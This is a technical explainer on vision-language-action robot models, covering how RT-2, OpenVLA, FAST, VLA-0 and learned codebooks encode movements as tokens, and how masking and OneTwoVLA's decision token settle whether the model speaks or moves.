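# Vision-language-action models that produce words and robot movements from one network

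## Background: robot policies, tokens and what it means to share an output

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces the movements of a robot. Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the term in *RT-2* in July 2023. They started from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, and trained it further until it could also produce movements. The resulting model, RT-2, could use the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to answer a question about a photograph and to push a can across a counter. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia now use VLAs, according to the newsletter Construction Physics.

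Vision-language-action models differ in how closely they connect words to movements. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, use one vocabulary and one set of weights for both. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in October 2024, connects words and movements inside one network but does not draw its movements from the word vocabulary. "One network produces both" can therefore mean several things, and whether speaking and acting remain one activity as these systems grow depends on which meaning is intended.

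### Policies and demonstrations

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, to what it does next. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(A | o), where o is the information available at that moment (camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints) and A is the movements to come. π gives the probability of each possible A given o. To run the robot, a program draws a movement from this distribution, has the motors carry it out, collects new images and repeats.

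The number of values needed to describe a movement depends on the degrees of freedom, the independent ways a mechanism can move. A hand in open space has six, because it can shift along three axes and turn about three. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to bring its hand to any position at any angle, and a seventh lets the elbow move while the hand stays still. According to *AgentWorld* (2025), the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, has seven, and the two-armed X-Trainer has six per arm. RT-2 commands the hand rather than the joints, using six numbers for shift and turn and one for the gripper.

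The control rate is the number of commands a robot receives per second, in hertz (Hz). It can vary widely within one machine. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that updates its map of the surroundings at 2 Hz, plans its path at 10 Hz, detects objects at 30 Hz and corrects its flight at 200 Hz, using motion sensors that may produce 1,000 readings a second. Large networks are slow by comparison. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (weights), ran at 1 to 3 Hz, and a version with 5 billion ran at about 5 Hz. Many later systems predict an action chunk, a short run of future movements, all at once, so the robot can carry out one chunk while the network computes the next.

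Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commands. For the recordings behind RT-2, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had people steer them through tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the person's movement at each recorded moment as the correct answer. The network receives the images and the instruction, together written o, and assigns a probability π to each possible movement. The training program computes a penalty, −log π(a | o), where a is the movement the person made. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave that movement a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gave it 0.05. The program adjusts the network's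 weights to reduce the total penalty over many examples. Imitation is attractive because nobody has to write rules for things like how firmly to grasp a wet cup (*Physical AI*, 2026).

A policy with a low penalty can still control a robot badly, because the recordings mostly cover situations that a skilled operator gets into. If the policy stops the gripper two centimetres short, the robot may be in a position the operator rarely reached, where another error is more likely. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), fresh camera images help the robot respond to such deviations, but only to the extent that the demonstrations cover the situation it has ended up in.

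### How a language model produces text

A language model builds text from tokens, the items of a finite vocabulary: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every item in the vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a text of three tokens is

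p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

and each further token adds one factor. It also adds one more run of the network, which matters little to someone reading a reply and a great deal to a robot arm waiting for a command.

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works in the model it introduces, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Inside the network, every token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. An encoder turns an image into vectors of the same length, which are placed among the vectors for words, so images don't need tokens from the vocabulary. The model's output, however, consists only of tokens. Getting movements from such a model requires either representing them as tokens or adding a second kind of output, and VLA designers have done both.

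Representing robot movements as tokens lets engineers mix text and recordings of robot operators in one training run without changing the network. This works because imitating an operator then becomes the same task as continuing a text, which is to predict the next token. In both cases, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

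### From Gato to RT-2

DeepMind's Gato (2022) put text, Atari button presses and a robot arm's joint torques into one kind of sequence. A single network with one set of weights captioned images, chatted, played the games and stacked blocks with a real arm. The preceding context determined whether a word, a button press or a torque came next. Gato therefore had a shared output before the term VLA was in use. Driess and colleagues distinguished PaLM-E from Gato by showing that training on one kind of task improved performance on others.

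PaLM-E (March 2023), whose largest version had 562 billion parameters, produced only text and left movement to a separate policy. If a person asked about a picture, the text was an answer and therefore an utterance, meaning text or speech addressed to a person. If the person wanted something done, the text was a step for the policy to carry out. For example, a request for help with a spilled drink calls for a plan to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and put it down. In the kitchen experiments, a much smaller network, RT-1, turned each step into motion, after which PaLM-E received a new image and could revise the plan. In the experiments with blocks on a table, PaLM-E issued an instruction once a second and the policy below it issued movements five times a second.

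This division of labour creates a bottleneck because the low-level policies have only a small set of skills, and the planner's knowledge can affect the robot's movements only through instructions that those policies can follow. Brohan and colleagues complained that such controllers gain nothing from what language models learn on the web. According to Lee, the plan for RT-2 was simply to remove the smaller model. The team took two vision-language models, PaLM-E and PaLI-X, and trained them on a mix of the robot recordings and ordinary image-and-text data, with each movement written as a string of tokens. They added no layers specifically for movement.

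In one test, researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. RT-2 had learned to match her name to her face from web data, and had learned the motion from the operators' demonstrations in the kitchens. The web data did not extend its physical skills beyond the range that the operators had demonstrated.

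### Two views of communication

Long before RT-2, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that a speaker who utters a sentence also performs an act, such as warning or promising, and may cause a further effect, such as fright. For example, a guest at a party may say "We have to get up early tomorrow" as an excuse for leaving. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, turned this idea into a planning method that handles requests and physical acts alike. Each act has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. Suppose a system's goal is for John to be outside the room. John can achieve this by walking out, provided that he is in the room and wants to go. If he does not yet want to go, the planner searches for an act that would change this. In their deliberately simple model, John will want to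 go once he believes that the system wants him to, and a request produces that belief. The planner adds the request to meet a missing condition, just as it might add fetching a ladder to another plan. If John already wants to leave, the planner does not add the request. The philosopher John Searle had already proposed that a request requires that the hearer is not obviously about to do the thing anyway. Cohen and Perrault derive this condition from planning in general, with no special rule for language.

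If that is right, a general agent needs no separate module for communicating. It can choose a sentence the same way it chooses a push, by its expected effects. But the argument doesn't show that one network should produce both words and movements, as RT-2 does. Cohen and Perrault's planner chooses which speech act to perform, and they leave aside how to put it into words. Their work supports having one process choose between speaking and moving, which a robot could do with speech and motor programs that share no weights.

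The opposing view is that speech and movement will become more separate because they have to work so differently. Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to match the web's billions of images and tokens soon, and they had to raise the share of robot examples in each training batch to keep a balance. Only 8.9% of PaLM-E's full training mixture concerned robots. Words come from a list, whereas a joint can stop at any angle. A listener can wait a second for a sentence, but a gripper closing on a glass needs its next command without delay. A speaker can also withdraw a mistaken claim, but nobody can take back a punch, a contrast drawn from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*. A movement module with its own weights and clock could meet these demands without slowing or disturbing the part that handles language. Speed is perhaps the weakest of these reasons taken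 alone. The drone plans at 10 Hz and steadies itself at 200 Hz, and both are part of controlling movement, so a difference in rate does not by itself distinguish speech from movement.

### Five levels of sharing

Much of the disagreement depends on what "shared" means. Speaking and acting can be shared or separate in five respects, and some observation would reveal a separation in each.

| Level of sharing | Shared when | What would show separation |
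|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Words and movements are items of one finite list | Movements leave the network as continuous numbers that correspond to no item of the list |
| Weights | The same parameters compute both | Deleting certain parameters stops all movement and leaves every written answer unchanged |
| Training signal | Errors in movement adjust the parameters that produce words | Further training on robot data leaves the answers to questions identical, token for token |
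| Choice | A computation inside the network settles whether a word or a movement comes next | A switch outside the network settles it, such as a fixed prompt format or a line of code |
| Timing | Words and movements queue in one stream, so that each waits for the other | The arm goes on receiving fresh commands while a sentence is still in production |

A system can handle words and movements together at some levels and separately at others. RT-2 uses the same vocabulary, weights and training signal for both. But when the prompt poses a robot task, the surrounding program permits only action tokens, which stand for parts of a movement, so the network doesn't choose between speaking and moving. In Gato, the context determines which it produces. PaLM-E and the policies beneath it are separate at every level in the table.

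π0 is harder to place. Its movements come from an action expert, a separate set of weights that reads the internal states of the vision-language part at every layer. Because of that close connection Kadam and Parsa class π0 as a single network, alongside RT-2 and OpenVLA. They put Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1 in a different class, since there a vision-language model running at 10 Hz passes its features to an action module running at 120 Hz. On the deletion test for weights, however, π0 falls on the separate side: without the action expert the arm would stop, and the vision-language part could still compute its text as before.

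## How movements are written as tokens

Before a vision-language model can learn from recordings of a robot, a program has to convert each recorded movement into tokens. The encoding limits how finely the robot can move and how quickly the network can produce commands. It also affects how much movements have in common with words once they share a vocabulary.

### RT-2's eight numbers

RT-2 writes each command as eight integers. The first is a flag for continuing or stopping, and the other seven specify shift, turn and gripper. Yevgen Chebotar and Tianhe Yu explain in DeepMind's announcement of RT-2 that if the flag signals a stop, the robot does not carry out the rest of the string.

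The flag has two settings, but the other seven quantities vary continuously. For each of them, the program divides the range of possible values into 256 bins of equal width w and replaces the value x with the number of its bin:

w = (high − low) / 256

bin = (x − low) / w, rounded down

Suppose that shifts along one axis range from −5 to +5 cm and are divided into 256 bins, each 0.39 mm wide. A shift of +1.0 cm is 6 cm above the bottom of the range, or 153.6 bin widths, so it falls in bin 153 (counting from 0). To turn the bin number back into a movement, the program uses the middle of the bin, −5 + 153.5 × 10/256 = 0.996 cm. The robot therefore moves 0.04 mm less than the operator did. The rounding error is at most half a bin, or 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for picking up a can.

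In training, robot data take the form of questions and answers. The network receives a camera image and the words "what action should the robot take to", followed by the task, and the correct answer is the string of numbers. Brohan and colleagues print several such strings from a version of RT-2 that writes a few words before it moves. When they asked which object in view might help to hammer a nail, the model produced "Rocks" and then 1 129 138 122 132 135 106 127. With ranges of ±5 cm and ±15 degrees, chosen here only for illustration, the string decodes as follows:

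| Number | Quantity | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Continue |
| 129 | Shift along x | +0.6 mm |
| 138 | Shift along y | +4.1 mm |
| 122 | Shift along z | −2.1 mm |
| 132 | Turn about x | +0.5 degrees |
| 135 | Turn about y | +0.9 degrees |
| 106 | Turn about z | −2.5 degrees |
| 127 | Gripper extension | Just below the middle of its range |

The 1 evidently means "continue", since every string the paper prints from this variant starts with 1 and then gives a movement. Zero falls on the border between bins 127 and 128, so with ranges like these the encoding cannot represent zero hand movement along an axis. The smallest shift it can represent is 0.2 mm in either direction.

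### Finding room in the vocabulary

The network needs 256 tokens, one for each bin. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so bin 132 could use the token "132". PaLM-E had no such set, so the researchers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens, which had stood for rare fragments of text, to the bins.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the same solution for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has only 100 free places for new tokens, so the developers overwrote the last 256 tokens in the vocabulary, which are also the least used. In PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a published reimplementation, the token number is the vocabulary size minus the bin number, so bin 1 takes the last token and bin 2 the one before it.

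RT-2's bins run from the smallest to the largest value in the data, so a single jerk in one recording can widen every bin. If one faulty reading widened the range from ±5 cm to ±50 cm, each bin would grow from 0.39 mm to 3.9 mm. OpenVLA instead divides the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles, so the most extreme values don't affect bin width.

An overwritten token still shares with words the machinery that produces it. At each step the network computes one internal vector, uses it to give every item i in the vocabulary a score s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

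p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The probabilities of all words and bins add up to one, so a higher probability for one bin leaves less for the words. But each token also has its own stored numbers, and training on robot data changes these for the overwritten tokens. The old meaning of the text plays no part in the movement. Brohan and colleagues compare the procedure to symbol tuning, in which a model learns to use arbitrary symbols as labels.

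The integers PaLI-X uses also occur in ordinary text, such as prices and bus routes, so the model may have learned from text that 132 comes just after 131. This could help because the training penalty does not depend on how far a wrong bin is from the right one. If the operator's movement fell in bin 153, the penalty depends only on the probability the network gave to bin 153. It is the same whether the remaining probability went to bin 154, which would barely change the movement, or to bin 20. With overwritten tokens, the network has to learn from robot data alone which bins are neighbours. The two versions of RT-2 did about equally well on average with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, but one had 55 billion parameters and the other 12 billion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the encoding.

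"Action token" usually means a token that represents a robot's movement. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for eight kinds of output that guide a robot, including written descriptions and code.

### What a second of movement costs

Giving every number its own token is affordable for a slow robot. RT-2 needs 8 tokens per command, so the 55-billion-parameter version, at 1 to 3 commands a second, produces 8 to 24 tokens a second. OpenVLA needs 7 per command and runs at about 6 Hz on one graphics card, which makes 42. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, worked with a two-armed robot that folds shirts. It has 14 dimensions to control and receives 50 commands a second:

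14 × 50 = 700 tokens per second

Writing 700 tokens for each second of movement requires producing tokens almost 30 times as fast as the largest RT-2 could. Predicting a whole second as one chunk helps a little because the network processes the camera images only once, but it still has to run 700 times, once per token.

Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but Pertsch and colleagues found that a high control rate also interferes with learning. If a joint turns 20 degrees in a second and each bin is 0.7 degrees wide, successive values are about six bins apart at 5 commands a second, but in the same or adjacent bins at 50. The network can then reach a low penalty by repeating the previous token, without using the camera images.

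To separate this effect from the difficulty of real movements, the researchers had a small network predict a smooth curve through four given points. They varied only the number of values sampled from the curve, from 25 to 800. Denser sampling did not make the curves themselves harder, but with binning it raised the error steeply, until the network just repeated the first value.

The effect may explain a setback in training OpenVLA. Its developers added DROID, a large collection of recordings made at 15 Hz, but the network kept predicting its tokens poorly, and they removed the collection for the last third of training. They suspected that DROID needed a larger share of the data or a larger model. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoding. With a compressed encoding and a smaller model than OpenVLA, they trained a policy on DROID that could do simple tasks in unfamiliar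 surroundings on three university campuses. This is evidence against the need for a larger model, but it doesn't rule out the need for a larger share of the data, because they trained the policy on DROID alone.

### Compressing a chunk

The FAST encoding compresses a chunk of movement much as JPEG compresses a photograph. It first scales each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the data become −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. Each wave's coefficient gives its strength, and a smooth movement needs only a few strong waves. FAST multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, which turns most of them into zeros.

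If a joint has four successive values, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the standard form of the transform gives the coefficients 0.800, −0.446, 0.000 and −0.032. After scaling and rounding, these become 8, −4, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.51 and 0.66, so two non-zero numbers are enough to reproduce the movement to within 0.04. The compression is greater for a joint with 50 values a second, because most of the added coefficients describe fast waves that a smooth movement barely contains.

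Finally, the program puts the coefficients of all dimensions in one row, slowest waves first, and applies byte-pair encoding, which many language models also use to build their vocabularies. This procedure merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, here 1,024. Long runs of zeros shrink to a few tokens. The resulting tokens replace the least used ones in the model's vocabulary, as in RT-2.

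Pertsch and colleagues compared the number of tokens per second of movement at similar accuracy:

| Recordings | Dimensions | Control rate | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 |

Except at the lowest rate, FAST needs close to 30 tokens per arm for each second of movement. A single FAST token can cover several dimensions and affects the whole chunk, rather than representing one quantity at one instant.

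Policies trained with binning made no progress at clearing a table or folding shirts, while those trained with FAST learned both tasks. OpenVLA also became much better at folding shirts with FAST. Without the merging step, the policies did worse but still better than with binning, so both parts of the compression contribute.

The network is still slow, taking about 750 milliseconds on one graphics card to generate one second of movement, compared with 100 milliseconds for π0 with its action expert. A delay of 750 milliseconds is short enough to keep the robot moving, but if the robot carries out the whole chunk, its last commands are based on an image 1.75 seconds old.

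FAST strings can also fail to decode. Tokens expand into different numbers of coefficients, while the reverse transform needs a fixed total. Text with one wrong token is usually still readable, but a FAST string that expands to the wrong length cannot be converted into movement as it is, so a program has to pad, cut or reject it (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*). The same coefficients can also have several valid spellings, just as different word pieces can add up to the same word. *TOAST* (2026) uses this in training by showing the policy various spellings of the same movement.

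### Movements as ordinary digits

A much simpler option is to keep the vocabulary unchanged and have the model write numbers as text. Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-0*, used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters without adding tokens or layers. They prompt the model for a set number of integers separated by spaces and train it on examples that contain the correct ones. Each integer, from 0 to 1,000 in the main version, is a rescaled movement value. Finer control requires only a larger range of integers, whereas RT-2 would need more tokens.

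On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, VLA-0 succeeded in 94.7% of trials. The best competitor that also hadn't trained on large collections of robot data reached 93.3%. OpenVLA-OFT, a modified OpenVLA that had such training, reached 97.1%. Reducing the range to 250 steps lowered VLA-0's success rate by 1.5 points, and increasing it to 4,000 brought no improvement. In four tasks with a real arm, VLA-0 beat SmolVLA by 12.5 points on average, although SmolVLA had trained on a large collection of recordings from that type of arm.

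Goyal and colleagues call the strategy largely unexplored, but Brohan and colleagues used a version of it in 2023. They trained a small relative of RT-2 to write two integers between −10 and 10 for a simulated tabletop task, and it succeeded 90% of the time. VLA-0's performance also depends on how its developers trained and ran it. During training, they hid random characters of the correct answer so that the network could not ignore the image and simply continue a row of numbers. Pertsch and colleagues had found the same shortcut with binning. Blocking it improved VLA-0's performance by 1.2 points, and averaging overlapping predictions added about two more.

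Writing movements as digits can take many tokens, though. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a three-digit number and its space take four tokens, so the shirt-folding robot would need 2,800 tokens a second. VLA-0 ran at 4 Hz on the real arm. The researchers didn't use averaging there because it would have required running eight copies of the model at once.

It is also uncertain how well other models handle written numbers. *VITA-VLA* (2025) tried giving its model the robot's state as text but abandoned the attempt because the model interpreted the values poorly. That problem involved reading numbers, which may be harder than writing them in a format the model has been trained on at length.

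VLA-0 uses one vocabulary for both words and movements, with no tokens reserved for movements. It writes "600" with the same tokens whether the digits are part of a price or a movement.

### Vocabularies that a network learns

Other researchers let training determine what each action token stands for. In the common method, vector quantisation, one network (the encoder) turns a chunk of movement into a few vectors. A program replaces each vector z with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a list of stored vectors, and the number of that entry becomes the token. *ActionCodec* (2026) writes the choice as

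c = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

A second network, the decoder, turns the codebook entries back into movement. Training adjusts the codebook and both networks so that the decoded movement stays close to the original. Many versions use several codebooks in sequence, each encoding the error left by the previous ones. In the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the first codebooks capture the rough motion and the later ones correct its details.

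MiniVLA, a model from Stanford AI Lab with about a seventh of OpenVLA's parameters, was tested with three ways of encoding movements. On 90 simulated tasks, ordinary binning gave 61.4% success, learned tokens for single commands gave 62.4%, and learned tokens for chunks of eight commands gave 77%. The gain therefore came mainly from encoding several commands together. More training data for the tokenizer can also help. *VQ-VLA* (2025) added simulated movements and reported up to 30% higher success in two long real-world tasks.

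A tokenizer can reconstruct movements accurately and still lead to a poor policy. Binning reproduces movements almost perfectly, but it did badly when Liu and colleagues compared encodings on the same small policy. Their own tokenizer learns to put the most important information first. The decoder can turn the first token alone into a complete but rough movement, and each further token refines it. QueST, an earlier learned tokenizer, does not order information this way.

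| Encoding | Simulated long tasks | Moving a ball, real arm | Stacking cups, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 14.4% | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| FAST | 23.0% | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| QueST | 48.2% | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Ordered tokens | 56.3% | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

FAST's results are partly due to Liu and colleagues' strict rule of rejecting every string that did not decode. The real-world counts are also small. Still, the ordered tokens came first in all three columns, and they can save time in larger models. One 3-billion-parameter model could write 16 tokens in 5 runs by producing later tokens in groups, and its success rate stayed at about 64%. With another model, the same shortcut lowered success from 56.8% to 50.6%. *FASTer* (2025) also uses learned tokens and produces them in blocks.

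Some newer tokenizers try to restore the relations between movements that arbitrary token numbers lose. *ActionPiece* (2026) adds training that preserves information about which movements are physically close. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) ties its first codebook to meaning and uses the later ones for fine detail.

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) used 27,271 recordings with written instructions to measure how much a movement reveals about the verb in its instruction. The movement added information that the first and last camera images did not contain, for example for "move" and "put", where the end states can look alike. Binning, FAST and ordinary learned tokens all lost some of this information, generally more the harder they compressed.

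Li and colleagues trained a tokenizer with an added requirement that a vision-language model with fixed weights had to reconstruct the instruction from the encoded movement alone. Some of the resulting tokens became specific to verbs. One occurred almost only in flipping movements, and another covered both "turn" and "lever vertical to front", which describe the same motion. In 96 simulated trials per encoding, policies with these tokens succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the same tokenizer without the language requirement and 31.2% for FAST.

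An action token can therefore share more with a word than a place in the same list, but it is less clear that this explains the improvement. The language requirement raised success by 29 points, but raised one measure of how well verbs can be identified from the tokens only from 37.3 to 39.1. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. They also used a small model and no real robot.

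Many recent models no longer generate their final movements from tokens, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) notes, but their developers may still use action tokens to train the backbone. According to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, this is because next-token prediction fits a vision-language model more directly than other forms of training.

### One list for text, images and movements

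*MM-ACT* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the shared list of tokens to pictures. Its model has the text tokens of an existing language model, 8,192 tokens for pieces of images and 2,048 for movements. The movement tokens come at the end of the list, so they don't replace any words. One network can write a plan, predict what the camera will show after the next chunk of movements, or produce that chunk. It learns all three tasks by filling in hidden tokens, with the same kind of penalty for each task.

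This design also generates movements faster, because the network fills in all the tokens of a movement in a single run instead of one after another. Text and images take several runs. The network's success rate was 96.3% on LIBERO. On eight simulated two-arm tasks, its success rate rose from 43.1% to 52.4% when Liang and colleagues trained it on text and images as well as movements.

Words and movements share one vocabulary, but the program never chooses between a word and a movement for the same position in the output. A marker before the input specifies text, image or movement, and the program then computes probabilities only for the matching part of the vocabulary.

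## What decides whether the model speaks or moves

In principle, a model whose vocabulary contains both words and movements could respond to an instruction with either. If someone asked it for the cup and two cups stood on the table, it could reach for one or write "Which one?" RT-2 has both kinds of token but cannot make this choice. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RT-2 as a vision-language model with an output space extended to include action tokens. That is accurate for the tokens the network can score, but which of them RT-2 can output depends on the prompt and on the decoder, the program that picks each token from the network's probabilities.

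### Removing the words

When RT-2 receives an ordinary question about an image, its decoder may pick any token. When the prompt poses a robot task, Brohan and colleagues let it pick only valid action tokens, because the robot cannot carry out anything else. Engineers call this masking. If A is the set of permitted tokens and s stands for the network's scores, the probabilities become

p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where i and j are in A

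and every token outside A gets a probability of zero. Here is an invented example with only four tokens, two words and two bins:

| Token | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 3.0 | 47% | 0% |
| "No" | 2.5 | 29% | 0% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 17% | 73% |
| 129 | 1.0 | 6% | 27% |

Without the mask, the words have 76% of the probability, and the most likely output is "Sure". The mask makes the robot move, most probably by the amount that bin 128 represents. It keeps the ratio between the two movements' probabilities at 2.7 to 1 but removes any information about how likely moving was compared with speaking. The last column would be the same if both words had scored −10, so someone who sees only the robot's movements cannot tell whether the network gave words a high probability or almost none.

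RT-2's stop flag is the closest thing it has to a status report during a task. The flag is meant to signal successful completion, and the model has no string of numbers to signal a problem, such as being unable to find a can.

*OpenVLA* describes a format that is just as strict. Each of the seven tokens in a command sets one quantity, so a word in the third position would replace the shift along one axis. The word would also be meaningless there. Under the conversion rule in PyTorch's reimplementation, token 5,000 of Llama 2's 32,000 would stand for bin 27,000, but there are only 256 bins. The command ends after the seventh token, which leaves no position for a remark.

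### The prompt as a switch

A decoder can apply the mask only if something has already separated robot tasks from other questions. In RT-2, a fixed question about what the robot should do marks a prompt as a robot task. This separation also determines what the output means. The PaLI-X version writes bins as ordinary integers, so "128" becomes a movement only because the surrounding program sends it to the arm.

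The open model in *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a marker in the prompt to specify which kind of response should follow, so whoever writes the prompt makes the choice before the network runs. Each robot prompt also contains the camera images, the instruction, a description of the robot and its type of control, and the state of its joints. The developers added 2,048 action tokens to the model's vocabulary and, in the first stage of training, used next-token prediction for both text and movements.

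A policy can depend heavily on the form of its prompt. In *Think Only When Needed*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, the modified OpenVLA, on simulated tasks. When they appended text from a memory of earlier demonstrations to the instruction, the average success rate fell from 92.47% to 3.00%. In 500 matched trials, the policy failed every time, whether the added text was relevant or meaningless text of the same length. It succeeded in 499 when the researchers restored the original prompt. A short rewording in the usual style, such as "put the black bowl on the plate" for "Place the black bowl on the plate", did not cause a comparable drop. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned one stable template during training and that any added text broke it. The experiment suggests that a fixed prompt format can work more as a learned trigger than as a sentence the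 model interprets, but it could not show a switch from moving to talking because OpenVLA-OFT produces only movements.

### Is the mask only a safety measure?

Someone who regards RT-2 as a unified model can reply that the mask only stops stray words from leaving the arm without a usable command, and that it changes nothing inside the network. Brohan and colleagues give the same reason for using the mask. It makes almost no difference if the unmasked network would produce action tokens after a robot prompt anyway.

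Training does push the network in that direction. Let M be the total probability of all action tokens before masking, and q(a) the probability of movement a after masking. Then p(a) = M × q(a), and the training penalty splits into two parts:

−log p(a) = −log M − log q(a)

The term with M grows as the network gives more probability to words, and the term with q grows as the network becomes less certain about the movement. If the operator's movement in the invented example fell in bin 128, the penalty would be 1.75, of which 1.43 comes from the term with M. Training reduces the penalty, so every robot example pushes M towards one.

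OpenVLA's developers found that the real robot's performance kept improving until the network correctly predicted more than 95% of the action tokens in its training data. If they measured accuracy over the whole vocabulary, the network's top prediction at that point was a word for fewer than 5% of those tokens.

But a high M does not show that the network chooses between words and movements based on the situation. RT-2's robot data pair every instruction with movements, so the network was never trained on a robot task where the right response was a sentence. It may have learned only that one prompt format precedes numbers. To find out, researchers would have to remove the mask and record M at the first position of the output while varying the situation and the format separately. They could do this with stored images, without moving the robot.

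- With the prompt fixed at "pick up the can", they could show one can, two cans or none. If M stayed near one throughout, the format would be settling the matter. If M fell when a question would help, and the words that followed were a sensible question, the mask would be hiding a real choice.
- With the image fixed, they could put the same request in the robot format and in ordinary conversational wording. A jump in M would show how much the wording alone contributes.

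Brohan and colleagues explain the purpose of the constraint but report no values of M. Without those values, the safety argument does not establish that the sharing extends to the choice between speaking and moving.

Such a probability is not hard to read. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reads it for a token that determines whether a model reasons before it answers, and measures the uncertainty by entropy. For two options, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. Training first rewards high entropy, so that the model tries both modes, and later rewards low entropy, so that it settles on one. The same measure applied to M would distinguish a close decision from one where the model almost always picks the same option.

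### A token for the decision

A model can learn to choose between writing text and moving if its training data contain both outcomes for the same kind of prompt. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model from π0 by adding two special tokens, one that starts text and one that starts a movement. At each step the network receives the current camera images, the instruction, its most recent text and the images from the moment it wrote that text. It then predicts one of the two tokens. If it predicts the text token, it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of what it has done and the next step. If it predicts the movement token, the action expert produces an action chunk. Anything a person says in the meantime is added to the instruction.

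The text is mostly for the model's own use, but it can also include speech to a person. When a person asked for another vegetable while beef was cooking, the model generated a question about which of three they wanted. The choice is therefore between text and movement, and whether the text addresses anyone depends on the words generated after that choice.

OneTwoVLA chooses whether to speak or move, but its movements, like those of π0, are not items of the word vocabulary. RT-2 includes movements in its vocabulary but does not make this choice. The decision adds little computing time: with equally short inputs, OneTwoVLA took 0.102 seconds to compute a movement, compared with 0.082 for π0. Writing 100 tokens of text took 2.3 seconds, during which the robot had to pause.

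Lin and colleagues used imitation to train the model to choose between reasoning and acting. They divided each demonstration into reasoning intervals and acting intervals, and placed the reasoning intervals where a subtask had just ended, an error had occurred or the robot had to consult a person. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google, found the boundaries between subtasks from 32 frames per recording. For one cooking task, human annotators judged 81.5% of Gemini's intervals correct. In a reasoning interval, the model should choose the text token if its latest text is out of date, and the movement token once it has updated that text. In an acting interval, it should always choose the movement token.

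The training data is lopsided because acting takes up most of a demonstration. Lin and colleagues found that the robot sometimes failed to start reasoning when it should have. They could address this by adding examples from acting intervals in which the text was deliberately out of date and the text token was the correct choice. They also trained the model to predict suitable movements from outdated text, so that failing to switch to reasoning would do less harm.

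### How often the decision is right

Lin and colleagues do not report how often the model picks the right token, and a single accuracy percentage would not be very informative. In one 183-second run of the cooking task, the model reasoned five times for a total of 16 seconds. In the remaining 167 seconds it computed a new movement every 0.2 seconds, so it chose to act about 835 times. A model that always chose to act would have been right in about 835 of 840 cases, or 99.4%, without ever writing a word. A useful test would separately count the times the model failed to reason when it should have and the times it paused to reason unnecessarily.

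Lin and colleagues give timings for two runs, the cooking task and a cocktail task, each with a four-step plan. The labelling method places a reasoning interval before the first step and after every step, so a four-step plan has five intervals. The model reasoned five times in each run, which matches the labelling but doesn't show that it reasoned at the right moments.

Other results measure the decision only together with everything else:

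| Test | OneTwoVLA | π0 | Separate planner and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three long tasks, average success | 87% | 57% | 63% |
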